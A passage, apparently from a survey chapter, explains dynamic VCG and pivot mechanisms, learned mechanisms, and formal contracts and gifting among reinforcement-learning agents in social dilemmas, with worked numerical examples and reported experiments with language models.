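| **Job B** | 8 | 6 |

Serving A first gives a total of 16, and serving B first gives 13, so A should go first. Without A, B would go first and get 8 instead of 6, so A pays 2. B pays nothing, because A would go first with or without B.

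At this price, A wants the first slot exactly when giving it to A is efficient. A prefers to pay 2 and go first if it would lose more than 2 by waiting, and 2 is what B would lose by waiting. If A's job were worth 9 in the second slot instead of 5, A would rather wait, and the efficient order would be B first, for a total value of 17 instead of 16.

A designer who sold the first slot by itself, as if the loser got nothing, would charge A 8. A would then net 2 from the first slot and would prefer to wait for the second, which is worth 5. The price is too high because A going first only delays B, which still keeps part of its value.

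### The same charge in every period

Bergemann and Välimäki apply this reasoning in every period. Let $a^*$ be the efficient decision today and $a_{-i}$ the decision that would be best for the others if player $i$ were absent. Let $W_{-i}$ be the highest welfare the others could achieve without $i$. Player $i$ pays

$$p_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\big[v_j(a_{-i})-v_j(a^*)\big]+\delta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[W_{-i}\mid a_{-i}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[W_{-i}\mid a^*\big]\Big),$$

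where $\delta$ is the discount factor and the expectations are over the next period's states. The sum is what the others lose today, and the second part is what they lose from tomorrow on. In the machine example, which has no discounting, B loses 8 today by not being served, but its job is still waiting tomorrow and will then be worth 6. The payment is $8+(0-6)=2$.

Bergemann and Välimäki use a similar scheduling problem in which every job loses value at the same rate. Suppose three jobs are worth 10, 8 and 5, and each period of delay multiplies their value by 0.9. The most valuable job goes first and delays the other two by one period each. Without it, the others would be worth $8+0.9\times5=12.5$ in total. The delay reduces that by 10%, so the first job's owner pays 1.25. The second job delays only the last one, so its owner pays 0.5 when its turn comes.

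The proof of honesty relies on the one-step deviation test, by which a player who can't gain from a single lie can't gain from a longer series of lies either. Suppose player $i$ will receive its marginal contribution, $W-W_{-i}$, from tomorrow on, where $W$ is the highest welfare that all the players can achieve together and $W_{-i}$ is the highest that the others can achieve without $i$. When we add up the player's value today, its payment and this continuation value, most terms cancel. This leaves the total welfare when the designer acts on $i$'s report today and efficiently afterwards, minus the welfare the others could have had without $i$ from today on. Player $i$ can't change the subtracted term, and an honest report maximises the rest, so a single lie doesn't help.

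The guarantee holds after every history, even if earlier reports were false, because the payment depends only on current reports. Honesty is also best whatever the others' current states are, so a player who learned those states would have no reason to change its report. Bergemann and Välimäki call this periodic ex post incentive compatibility. It is "periodic" because a player may still regret its report after learning something in a later period.

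This is weaker than dominance, because it assumes that the other players report honestly. A player might do better to lie today if an honest report would provoke a rival into lying tomorrow. The same problem arose in the fishery example, where a crew punished its neighbour for restraint.

Players also have no reason to leave, because at every point a player's marginal contribution is at least what it would get by opting out for good while the designer chose the best plan for the others. The designer needs to commit only to the current period's payments, since a plan that maximises welfare today is still the best plan tomorrow. Guo and Hörner's rule lacks this property.

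Other payment schedules can give the same incentives, because a player cares only about the present value of what it pays. Bergemann and Välimäki single out theirs by requiring that players who can no longer affect any decision stop paying and receiving money. If the designer charged less now and more later, a player who cared only about today's decision could get the one it wanted cheaply and then leave. If the designer demanded a deposit, some players would refuse to take part. When the range of possible preferences is rich enough, the dynamic pivot mechanism is the only efficient mechanism that meets this requirement and guarantees honesty and participation.

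### A licence whose value the holder discovers

The dynamic payment matters most when a decision produces information. Suppose the designer awards a licence for one period at a time, and only the holder learns more about its value. Bergemann and Välimäki show that the efficient holder, firm $i$, should pay $(1-\delta)W_{-i}$ per period and the other firms should pay nothing. Here $W_{-i}$ is the highest total welfare the other firms could achieve without firm $i$, and multiplying by $(1-\delta)$ spreads it evenly over time.

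For example, suppose the licence is worth 7 per period to firm A and 5 to firm B, and $\delta=0.9$. It is worth either 0 or 9 per period to firm C, with equal probability, and C finds out which after holding it for one period. C's expected value of 4.5 is the lowest of the three, but C should get the licence first. If it turns out to be worth 9, C keeps it, and otherwise A takes over. This plan is worth 76.5, compared with 70 for giving the licence to A for ever.

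C pays 7 per period, because A would otherwise have the licence. C loses 2.5 on average during the trial. In return, it has an even chance of earning 2 in every later period. That chance is worth 9 today, so C is willing to take part.

A does better to report its value honestly and wait than to exaggerate it and take the licence at once. If A exaggerated, it would pay 6.75 per period, because without A the others could try C and fall back on B. This would leave A 0.25 per period, or 2.5 in all. If A reports honestly and C's trial fails, A gets the licence from the next period at a price of 5 per period, which is what the licence is worth to B. This chance is worth 9 to A.

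The price of 6.75 is higher than either rival's expected value. Bergemann and Välimäki attribute the difference to the option to switch, which makes the rivals together worth more than either one alone because the designer can drop C if the trial fails. With only two firms, there is no other rival to switch to, so the winner pays its rival's current expected value, as in an ordinary second-price auction. The price stays the same while one firm keeps the licence, because the others learn nothing during that time.

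### Trade, deficits and entry fees

In Bergemann and Välimäki's model, the designer never has to pay out money, because a player's presence can't make the others better off when the designer can choose from the same decisions without that player. Trade is different, because without the seller there is nothing to sell. Ng and colleagues show that if the mechanism ignores this difference, a seller who doesn't trade must pay the buyer's value to keep its own good.

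The alternative is to treat "no trade" as the starting point. If a good is worth 3 to the seller and 8 to the buyer, the buyer pays 3 and the seller receives 8. Each gains 5, the full benefit of the trade, and the designer loses 5.

Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, proves that if preferences are unrestricted, every efficient mechanism with the periodic guarantee of honesty is a dynamic Groves mechanism. Each player receives the others' welfare minus an amount that its own report can't affect, and the designer can choose only that amount.

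An entry fee is one way to use this freedom. Yoon (2015), in *On budget balance of the dynamic pivot mechanism*, asks when fixed fees at the start can cover the expected deficit. A fee can't exceed what the player with the worst starting position expects to gain, or that player will stay out.

Yoon's introductory example has a buyer and a seller who can trade one unit in each of two periods, without discounting. Their values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the expected deficit is 1/6 per period. If values are drawn afresh in the second period, even a buyer whose value is 0 in the first period expects to gain 1/6 in the second, as does a seller whose first-period value is 1. Each will pay a fee of 1/6, and the two fees cover the total deficit of 1/3. If values never change, those two players expect to gain nothing in either period, so the designer can't charge them anything and the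 deficit remains.

With more periods, fees can work even if values change slowly. Suppose both values are either 0 or 1 and stay the same from one period to the next with probability $\alpha$. Over an endless horizon, fees cover the deficit if

$$\delta\ge\frac{1}{3-2\alpha}.$$

The discount factor must be at least 0.83 when $\alpha=0.9$ and at least 0.98 when $\alpha=0.99$. With only two periods, fees can't cover the deficit for any $\alpha$ above 1/2.

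Yoon's general theorem covers any finite set of states, as long as every state can eventually follow every other, the process doesn't move in a fixed cycle, and the designer's decisions don't affect the process. Under these conditions, fees balance the budget if the players are patient enough. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that efficient one-shot trade with private values is generally impossible without a subsidy if participation is voluntary. Repeated interaction removes this obstacle because a player who has nothing to gain today may have something to gain later.

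The theorem doesn't apply to the licence example, where decisions determine what firms learn. It can also conflict with the assumption behind Bergemann and Välimäki's uniqueness result that each player has a possible state in which it values nothing and will never value anything again. If players may start in such a state, the designer can't charge an entry fee. The budget also balances only in expectation at the outset, so somebody must cover the shortfall if the players trade more than expected.

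### Balancing the budget in every period

Susan Athey and Ilya Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, require the players' payments to add up to zero in every period. In exchange, they accept a weaker incentive to be honest. Telling the truth gives each player the best payoff on average over what the others may know, but not necessarily in every case.

In a one-shot setting, the solution is to reward each player for the average effect of its report on the others, who pay the reward. The designer calculates this average from known probabilities, so those who pay can't influence how much they should expect to pay. This method fails when players report repeatedly over time, because later probabilities depend on earlier reports.

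Suppose a seller learns in period 1 whether its cost is 2 or 8. In period 2, a buyer learns whether the good is worth 4 or 10 to them, and the two may trade. All these possibilities are equally likely. If the cost is 2, they should always trade, and if it is 8, they should trade only when the buyer's value is 10.

To make the seller honest, the designer can have the buyer pay the seller the buyer's expected value from trading, which is 7 after a report of 2 and 5 after a report of 8. To make the buyer honest, the designer can charge the buyer the seller's reported cost whenever they trade. Giving that charge to the seller is the natural way to balance the budget, but it gives a low-cost seller a reason to lie, because the seller's report then sets the price it receives. A low-cost seller nets $7+2-2=7$ by telling the truth, while claiming a cost of 8 earns it 5 plus an even chance of a profit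 of 6, or 8 on average.

Athey and Segal solve this by paying each player only for the change that its new report makes to the others' expected welfare. Here the buyer still pays the reported cost when it trades but gets back the average of that charge, which is 2 after a report of 2 and 4 after a report of 8. An honest buyer's net charge then averages zero whatever the seller has said, so inflating the cost no longer brings in money. The low-cost seller gets $7-2=5$ by telling the truth and $5-1=4$ by lying. The high-cost seller gets $5-4=1$ by telling the truth and $7-8=-1$ by lying. (The full rule also takes 6 off both of the seller's rewards so that they average zero, which leaves these comparisons unchanged.)

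The refund doesn't affect the buyer's incentives because the buyer's own report can't change it. But if the seller reports a cost of 8 and the buyer reports a value of 4, no trade takes place and the seller still owes the buyer a refund of 4. The seller would walk away at that point if it could, so the mechanism needs a court or something similar to enforce the refund.

If the relationship continues, the players can enforce the mechanism themselves. They make the decisions and payments without a designer, and anyone who refuses to pay loses the benefits of future cooperation. Athey and Segal prove that this works if the players are patient enough and the effect of their current states wears off over time. A player in a bad position today then expects roughly the same long-run benefits as anyone else, and for a patient player these outweigh any single payment. A player whose value is permanently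 low doesn't expect those benefits. Their model also allows for hidden actions.

In Yoon's comparison of the two approaches, his fees keep the stronger, periodic guarantee of honesty and don't require the players' values to evolve independently, but they rely on a designer committed to making future payments. Independence isn't needed because the future terms in the payment formula cancel when decisions don't affect how values evolve, so the players face a one-shot VCG mechanism in every period.

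### Players who act for themselves

Players in these models mostly just report, whereas players in a Markov game act. To handle actions, Ng and colleagues have each player submit a value for every possible joint action in each period. The mechanism picks the joint action with the highest total value, the players carry it out, and each pays the VCG charge. The protocol assumes that players comply with the mechanism's choice.

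The players have to agree on how to treat future payments. In one example, two agents stand at the entrance to a tunnel that only one can enter. The treasure at the end is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If both report these values, the first agent enters and pays 90. But if the first agent deducts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the second agent enters and pays 10.

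Ng and colleagues have every player deduct its expected future payments, and prove that honest reports are then an equilibrium at every step. But the mechanism counts money paid to it as a loss, so it may reject the joint action with the highest total rewards because that action leads to larger payments later. Bergemann and Välimäki's designer avoids this by comparing values without deducting payments.

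### When the designer must learn the environment

The dynamic pivot mechanism requires the designer to know how every decision changes the odds of what follows. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (Lyu, Meng and colleagues, 2022) studies a seller who starts without this knowledge. The seller goes through the same kind of Markov decision process $T$ times, each time from the same state, while the buyers report their rewards. The seller can see the state, so the buyers' private information is what each state and decision is worth to them. Lyu and colleagues point out that this isn't a Markov game, because only the seller acts.

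The seller aims at what they call the Markov VCG mechanism. It follows the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises total welfare and charges each buyer once per round:

$$p_i=V^{\pi_{-i}}(R_{-i})-V^{\pi^*}(R_{-i}).$$

Here $R_{-i}$ is the total reward of everybody except buyer $i$, $\pi_{-i}$ is the policy that would maximise it, and $V$ is the expected total over the round.

Learning the right prices is hard because the seller never uses $\pi_{-i}$, since buyer $i$ is always there. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries policies that look promising and learns little about the rest, so it can find a good allocation without learning the right prices. Lyu and colleagues' seller therefore first ignores rewards and explores where it knows least. If this phase lasts $K$ rounds, the error in each later round is of order $1/\sqrt K$, and the total loss is of order $K+T/\sqrt K$, which is smallest when $K$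 is about $T^{2/3}$.

The resulting regret relative to a VCG mechanism designed with full knowledge is of order $T^{2/3}$, higher than the $\sqrt T$ common in online reinforcement learning. Ignoring constants, this is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. Lyu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can simultaneously do better than order $T^{2/3}$ on welfare, the buyers' utility and the seller's utility. The seller can choose who bears the uncertainty. Buyers pay more if it uses a high estimate for the first term of the price and a low one for the second, and the seller earns less if it does the reverse.

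Some designers can't experiment and have only records of past decisions. *Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error can then fall in proportion to $K^{-1/3}$, where $K$ is now the number of recorded rounds, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The records must also cover the situations that the relevant policies would lead to, including policies for a world without buyer $i$. If a seller has always served its largest customer first, its records contain little evidence of how the others would have done without that customer. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an agency allocating public goods should bear the uncertainty itself, while a company that wants profit would pass it on to the buyers.

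Real markets don't restart after every round. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, let the market continue forever and measure long-run averages. This makes the problem harder because the market takes time to settle after each policy change, and a dishonest bidder can steer it into a bad state from which it recovers slowly.

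The seller therefore changes policy only at the end of increasingly long episodes. Each episode starts with a settling-in phase in which bidders pay nothing. The seller also gives every allocation some minimum probability in every state, so it keeps learning about policies it doesn't use. This permanent experimentation lowers welfare slightly, so average regret falls to a level the designer can make as small as it likes, but not necessarily to zero.

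The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that any state can follow any other in a single step, whatever the seller does. The fishery doesn't satisfy this assumption, because an open fishery can't close while both crews restrain.

### What approximate honesty means

A learned mechanism can't guarantee that no one gains by lying, because its prices contain errors. For their online seller, Lyu and colleagues require that a buyer's total gain from lying grow more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. The average gain per round then goes to zero, but the total can still grow without limit, for example at order $T^{2/3}$. The guarantee is therefore much less reassuring for a buyer who plans to leave after fifty rounds than for one who stays for a million. In the version that learns from records, the possible gain shrinks as the data grow, provided that the data cover the relevant policies.

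The definitions also differ in which lies they cover. In both 2022 papers, a dishonest buyer reports according to a fixed false reward function. This leaves out a buyer who lies while the seller is exploring and is honest afterwards. Leon and Etesami let the dishonest bidder change its strategy over time, but they assume that all the others follow fixed rules that depend only on the state and the allocation. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover bidders who respond to one another's bids.

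When honesty is only approximately optimal, there is also less reason to expect players to be honest. Even an ordinary second-price auction has bad equilibria. Suppose one bidder values the item at 10 and bids 0, while another values it at 8 and bids 12. The second bidder wins and pays nothing, and the first can't gain by outbidding the second because it would have to pay 12. People usually dismiss this equilibrium because honest bidding is a dominant strategy, so neither bidder has a reason to do anything else. That argument no longer applies if honesty is only nearly optimal, yet the efficiency results for learned mechanisms assume that every player is honest.

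## Contracts that players propose to one another

Most of the mechanisms so far need an outsider to set and collect payments. Players can sometimes replace the outsider with a contract that moves money between them. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a contracting stage to the start of a Markov game. One player proposes a rule for who pays whom, depending on the state and everyone's actions. The payments must always add up to zero. Any other player can veto the proposal. If nobody does, the payments apply throughout the game. Otherwise, the players play the original game.

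A small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 1.5, which a player who defects pays to the other player. In a standard version of the game, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the other player does. With the contract signed, the payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
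|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, and any fine above 1 would also make cooperating better. Both players would accept the fine voluntarily, because they prefer −1 to the −2 they would get without a contract. But they need a court, or a program that controls their money, to make a defector pay.

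### Why every equilibrium is efficient

The main theorem covers Markov games in which all players can observe the states and actions. If the players can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracting maximises social welfare. The theorem therefore gives strong implementation, which was hard to achieve in the work on taxes and subsidies.

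To see why it holds, let $W^*$ be the highest total reward the players can achieve, and let $v_j$ be player $j$'s reward if anyone vetoes the contract. Suppose the contract specifies a policy that achieves $W^*$. It requires anyone who departs from the policy to pay the others a very large sum, and it uses fixed payments to divide $W^*$ into agreed shares.

Once the players have signed, a player who always follows the policy gets at least its share. If the others comply, it gets exactly its share, and if someone deviates, its compensation is larger than anything it could lose afterwards. So every equilibrium under the contract gives each player at least its share. Since the shares add up to $W^*$, no player can get more, and the players must be behaving optimally.

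The other players will sign if their shares are slightly better than what they get after a veto. The proposer, player $i$, can therefore secure an amount as close as it likes to

$$W^*-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j.$$

So in any equilibrium of the whole game, the proposer gets at least this much, and every other player $j$ gets at least $v_j$, because it could have used its veto. These minimums add up to $W^*$, so every equilibrium is efficient.

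With three or more players, two players who answer a proposed contract at the same time may both veto it even if they like it, because each expects the other to veto it anyway. Answering in turn prevents this because, if no one has vetoed yet, the last player knows that its answer decides whether the contract takes effect.

With eight agents and eight actions each, a contract that sets a separate payment for every joint action would have to cover about 16.8 million joint actions in every state. Christoffersen and colleagues show that when deviations are detectable, the contract needs only a test of whether a player has departed from the efficient policy and a fine for doing so. The players still have to work out the efficient policy.

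The test must also identify who broke the agreement. In the fishery, a closure proves that a crew grabbed, but not which one. If crew A had to pay crew B after every closure, this would deter A but give B another reason to grab. Making B pay A instead would give A that extra reason. The crews need records of each other's catches to tell who grabbed.

The later journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), also covers players who can't observe everything and sets of contracts too small for the main theorem to apply. Full efficiency is no longer guaranteed in these cases, but a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare.

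### A contract for the fishery

The two crews could agree that if one grabs and the other restrains, the one that grabs pays the other 1.2. Like a fine of the same size, this contract makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, but mutual grabbing remains one too, even though a crew that restrains alone would collect 1.2.

A transfer of 3.8 eliminates every bad equilibrium, including those that depend on memory. A crew that always restrains then gets at least 20 whatever its neighbour does. If the neighbour always grabs, for example, the crew collects 3.8 every other period, which is worth $3.8/0.19=20$. The two crews can get at most 40 between them, so in every equilibrium each gets exactly 20 and the fishery stays open. A fine paid to a designer can't guarantee a crew this much, because the victim of a grab receives none of the fine.

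The proposer can also ask for money in return for its signature. If a veto leads both crews to grab, each gets about 10.5. The other crew will therefore pay up to about 9.5 for the contract, which leaves the proposer with about 29.5 of the 40. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can charge 1 and finish with 0, the payoff it would get by defecting alone.

The theorem concerns only the total, so it allows this very unequal division between two identical crews. Tossing a coin to choose the proposer would give each crew 20 on average, but one of them would still do badly. The crews could also ban signing fees, which works in a symmetric game, but in other games some players would lose from the efficient policy and would veto it unless compensated.

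An unequal division can also make the contract harder to enforce. Suppose the crew that didn't propose pays its 9.5 in instalments, about 0.95 for each period in which both crews restrain. It then has less to lose from a closure, so the transfer needed to stop it from grabbing rises from 1.2 to 3.

The proposer's advantage depends on what the crews expect after a veto. If they can remember past actions and would restrain themselves even without the contract, each still gets 20 after a veto, so the proposer can't charge anything.

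The theorem can also fail when behaviour depends on past play, because what follows a veto can then depend on which contract the players turned down. Suppose crew A proposes an empty contract, grabs once while B restrains, and both restrain from then on. If either crew departs from this plan, both grab for ever. A gets 21.2 and B gets 16.2. If A proposes any other contract, B vetoes it unless it gives B more than 20, and after a veto both crews restrain from the start. A can therefore get no more than 20 from any other contract, so it proposes the empty one. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, yet the total is 37.4 instead of 40. The theorem holds if behaviour depends only on the current state, because every veto then has the same consequences.

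### Why a second proposer can spoil the result

The theorem also requires a single proposer, and Christoffersen and colleagues give a counterexample with two. Economists had already found a similar problem. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied players who make binding promises before a game to pay one another for certain choices, and showed that the outcome isn't always efficient, even when everybody knows everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to write.

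In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets −1. Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each player still gets 2. A player who defects instead earns 2 more from the game but loses the payment of 2, so neither can gain by defecting.

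But player 1 can do better by changing its promise. It offers player 2 a payment of 2.1 for cooperating if player 1 also cooperates, and 1.1 if player 1 defects. Player 2 still does better by cooperating, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 then defects and gets $4-1.1=2.9$, while player 2 gets 0.1. Player 2 could gain by changing its promise in the same way. The original promises are therefore not an equilibrium, although they led to the highest total payoff.

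Unlike a formal contract, a unilateral promise doesn't need the other player's consent. Player 2 would veto a contract that left it with 0.1 if the alternative were 2, but it can't veto player 1's promise. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Jackson and Wilkie for the conclusion that unilateral promises won't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. However, how much a player gains from the trick depends on the payoffs. A fishing crew that always grabbed and paid its neighbour to always restrain would keep about $26.3-10.5=15.8$, which is less than the 20 it gets from mutual restraint.

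### Gifts without a contract

Players could also give each other rewards during the game without an agreement, which reinforcement learning researchers call gifting. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues prove in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) that gifting doesn't change the pure-strategy equilibria of a one-shot game. Players choose their gifts and actions at the same time, so a gift can't influence anyone's action and only lowers the giver's payoff. All gifts are therefore zero in every pure equilibrium, and the players' actions form an equilibrium of the original game.

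The same reasoning applies to a Markov game if behaviour depends only on the current state and gifts don't affect the state. In that case, nobody can respond to a gift later, so nobody gives one. If players remember gifts, however, they can reward those who give and punish those who don't. Wang and colleagues note that repeated play can create new equilibria in which one player's behaviour depends on receiving a gift.

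Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learning agents reach. Wang and colleagues use the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt or forage. Two hunters get 2 each, a forager always gets 1, and a lone hunter gets −2, −6 or −10 depending on the version. Both hunting and both foraging are equilibria. Hunting is worthwhile only if the other player's probability of hunting is at least 75% in the mildest version and about 92% in the harshest, so learners tend to settle on foraging. In experiments with deep Q-networks, a common type of reinforcement learner, adding gifts made the players more likely to end up hunting. The players stopped giving gifts as their strategies settled.

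This wouldn't help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A contract can help because the players commit, before they act, to payments that depend on their actions.

### Training agents to use contracts

At first, learning agents behave badly under any contract, so contracts look worthless and the agents reject them. As a result, they never get the experience that would show them what a contract is worth.

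Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, which trains agents in two phases. The agents first learn policies for playing the game under many different contracts. They then keep those policies and learn which contracts to propose and accept. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a single policy for many different weightings of its goals.

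The tests covered five domains, including a public goods game and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. The pollution simulation is Cleanup, in which agents earn rewards by picking apples that grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so every agent would rather leave it to the others. In Harvest, the shared-resource game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An agent that picks every apple in a patch gets a larger reward now but reduces everybody's future harvest.

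Under the contracts in Cleanup, the other agents pay whoever removes waste. Under those in Harvest, an agent that picks apples where few are left pays the others.

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents, with five training runs for each setting. They compared contracting with gifting, separate training (each agent pursues only its own reward) and joint training (a single learner controls all the agents and maximises their total reward). Contracts generally produced higher total rewards than gifting or separate training, except in the public goods game and in Harvest with two agents. Two agents put less pressure on the apple supply than eight do, which may have left the contract little to improve.

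Joint training directly optimizes the agents' total reward, but it has to search over all agents' actions at once, which becomes difficult with eight agents. Contracting lets each agent learn its own policy.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem very closely. The theorem assumes an extremely rich set of contracts, while the agents chose from simple ones with a single adjustable payment. The researchers also solved much of the problem themselves by deciding that the payment should be for removing waste or for picking scarce apples. In an unfamiliar setting, someone would have to work out what to pay for.

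*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates part of that search. Its method uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial by how informative it is expected to be, and optimises for a contract's feasibility as well as its performance. In tests on social dilemmas, the method found feasible contracts that improved coordination and total rewards.

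### Sharing a fixed part of everything

In a simpler contract, each player promises the others a fixed share of its future rewards, regardless of what actions anyone takes. This gives the others a stake in that player's success. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest share that players can give away while still making cooperation dominant. They define the game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that all players can keep under this condition.

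In their Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player 1, and cooperating gives the other player 3. If each player keeps a share $s$ of its rewards and gives the rest to the other, a player who defects gains $s$ but loses $3(1-s)$, its share of the reward the other player no longer gets. The gain and the loss are equal at $s=3/4$, so players must hand over at least a quarter of their rewards for cooperating to be as good as defecting, and slightly more for it to be strictly better.

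In larger groups, the share of its rewards that each player can keep depends on who affects whom. Suppose there are three players and the benefit of 3 from each player's cooperation is split equally between the other two. Each player can then keep only 3/5 of its rewards. If each player instead benefits only the next one in a circle, it can keep 3/4, as long as it gives the remaining quarter to the player whose cooperation it depends on. Sharing equally with both other players would waste part of the incentive, and each player could again keep only 3/5.

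The gap grows with group size. By the same arithmetic, ten players who all affect one another can keep only a quarter of their rewards, while ten players in a circle can still keep three quarters. Willis and colleagues use a linear program to find the best pattern of transfers for any one-shot dilemma that fits their definition.

In the fishery, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if each crew gives 24% of its catch to the other. When both restrain, the transfers cancel out. When only one grabs, it hands over 24% of 5, which is 1.2, the same transfer as in the earlier contract. Mutual grabbing stops being an equilibrium once the crews share more than 40%. Under this scheme, no proposer can demand most of the gains. The crews only need to measure each other's total catch, so they don't have to define a grab or prove that one took place.

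In most Markov games, the self-interest level is too hard to work out by hand. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates it by experiment. Agents first learn selfish policies, and the experimenters then gradually increase the share of rewards that the agents exchange until they cooperate. The result shows when agents trained with a particular learning method start to cooperate, which is weaker evidence than a proof that cooperation is dominant.

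### When nobody can prove who defected

Real contracts are often incomplete, because the parties can't foresee everything or can't prove what happened. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, argue that the best outcome may then require players who care about one another. They study one-shot games with an uncertain state of the world $\omega$. A mechanism $M$ can add payments, restrict actions or make recommendations, but it must treat some states alike.

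They define the cooperation gap as the average difference between the highest possible welfare and the welfare of the best equilibrium among self-interested players:

$$\Delta(M)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[W^*(\omega)-\overline W(M,\omega)\big].$$

Their main theorem states that this gap is positive for every permitted mechanism. This follows almost immediately from the theorem's assumption that, under every such mechanism, there is a positive probability of being in a state where none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium.

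Two lemmas describe when mechanisms fail. The first concerns defection that nobody can prove. If the evidence looks the same whether or not a player defected, the contract must pay that player the same amount in both cases. The payment then has no effect on the player's choice, so in a strict social dilemma, where defecting is always better for the individual, the player defects.

The second lemma concerns limits on payments. If a player can gain more by defecting than the contract can take away, the contract won't prevent the defection. In the fishery, if a court refused to enforce transfers above 1, a player would still gain 0.2 by grabbing once.

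These results don't contradict Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the players can observe everything and agree on payments as large as they need. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply under those conditions. In the fishery, a transfer of 3.8 is enough if catch records identify the culprit, but if the crews can prove only that the fishery closed, no zero-sum transfer based on closures can deter both of them.

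In many real cases, evidence of defection is available only some of the time. Suppose inspectors catch one grab in ten. A transfer of 12 then costs a grabber 1.2 on average, which is just enough to deter grabbing. Large transfers can therefore make up for infrequent detection, as long as the crews can afford them.

The lemmas also leave out repeated play. Two crews may both know who grabbed without being able to prove it to a court, but they can still punish the culprit by grabbing in later periods, so they may not need a contract. Huang and colleagues discuss another objection, which Maskin and Tirole raised in 1999. Parties who can predict their future payoffs and commit not to renegotiate may be able to write a good contract without describing every possible event. Other economists have disputed whether real parties can do either.

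### How much the players need to care

Huang and colleagues model a caring player as one who maximises

$$u_i+\lambda W,$$

where $u_i$ is its own payoff, $W$ is the total and $\lambda$ measures how much weight it gives to the total. If $\lambda$ is large enough, the best outcome becomes an equilibrium, provided that the players can tell which outcome is best and that departing alone either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged without benefiting the player who departs. An efficient outcome that was already an equilibrium remains one for any positive $\lambda$ that all the players share.

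In the fishery, a crew that grabs once gains 1.2 but reduces its neighbour's reward by 3.8, so the total falls by 2.6. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium if $\lambda$ is at least $1.2/2.6$, or about 0.46. At that threshold, each crew values the other's reward about a third as much as its own.

Players who care only about the group's total payoff can still fail to coordinate. In Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, two foragers get a total of 2, and if one of them hunts alone instead, the total falls to −1 even in the mildest version. Such players would therefore keep foraging if they expected each other to forage. This game doesn't meet Huang and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, which requires cooperation to raise the total whatever the others do.

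They also prove that in a strict dilemma, everyone does better when all cooperate in the best way than in any equilibrium of self-interested players without a contract. This doesn't show that every player would also do better than under the best available contract.

### Tests with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested five language models on versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt in which players also chose how much effort to make. Contracts could depend on whether a player cooperated but not on its effort. Some models had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's total, and some had neither. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models reached the best joint outcome in these percentages of games:

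| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| **Contract without enforcement** | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100 |
| **Enforced contract** | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

With enforced contracts, the selfish models cooperated about 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma but often made little effort. When effort was not part of the game, the gap between selfish and group-minded models fell from about 60 percentage points to a statistically insignificant 16. This supports the claim that players shift to defecting in ways the contract doesn't cover.

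The test provides less evidence about whether caring is necessary. A model told to maximise the total only has to follow its instructions, so a score near 100% is unsurprising. Models with no instruction (middle column) usually reached the best outcome after agreeing to a contract that nobody would enforce, which purely self-interested players would have ignored. Yet from games without contracts, Huang and colleagues estimate that four of the five models gave almost no weight to others' payoffs. Those estimates evidently don't predict how the same models behave after making an agreement.

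In a separate fishing simulation, groups of agents that all aimed to maximise the total catch kept the stock alive about four months longer than selfish groups and caught more. Enforced contracts reduced the total catch when the fish grew back at a fixed, known rate. The cause was a badly written contract rather than missing evidence. An ideal contract was possible in that case, but the agents set their catch limits too low and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was inefficient.

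Caring agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues warn that even one selfish agent can cause a collapse while earning more than the others. They suggest that artificial agents could inspect one another's code before agreeing to work together.

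## A principal that pays agents state by state

The contracts in Huang and colleagues' tests couldn't depend on effort. But a payer can encourage effort it can't see if that effort changes the odds of a result it can see. For example, a shop owner who can't watch the sales staff can pay them a commission.

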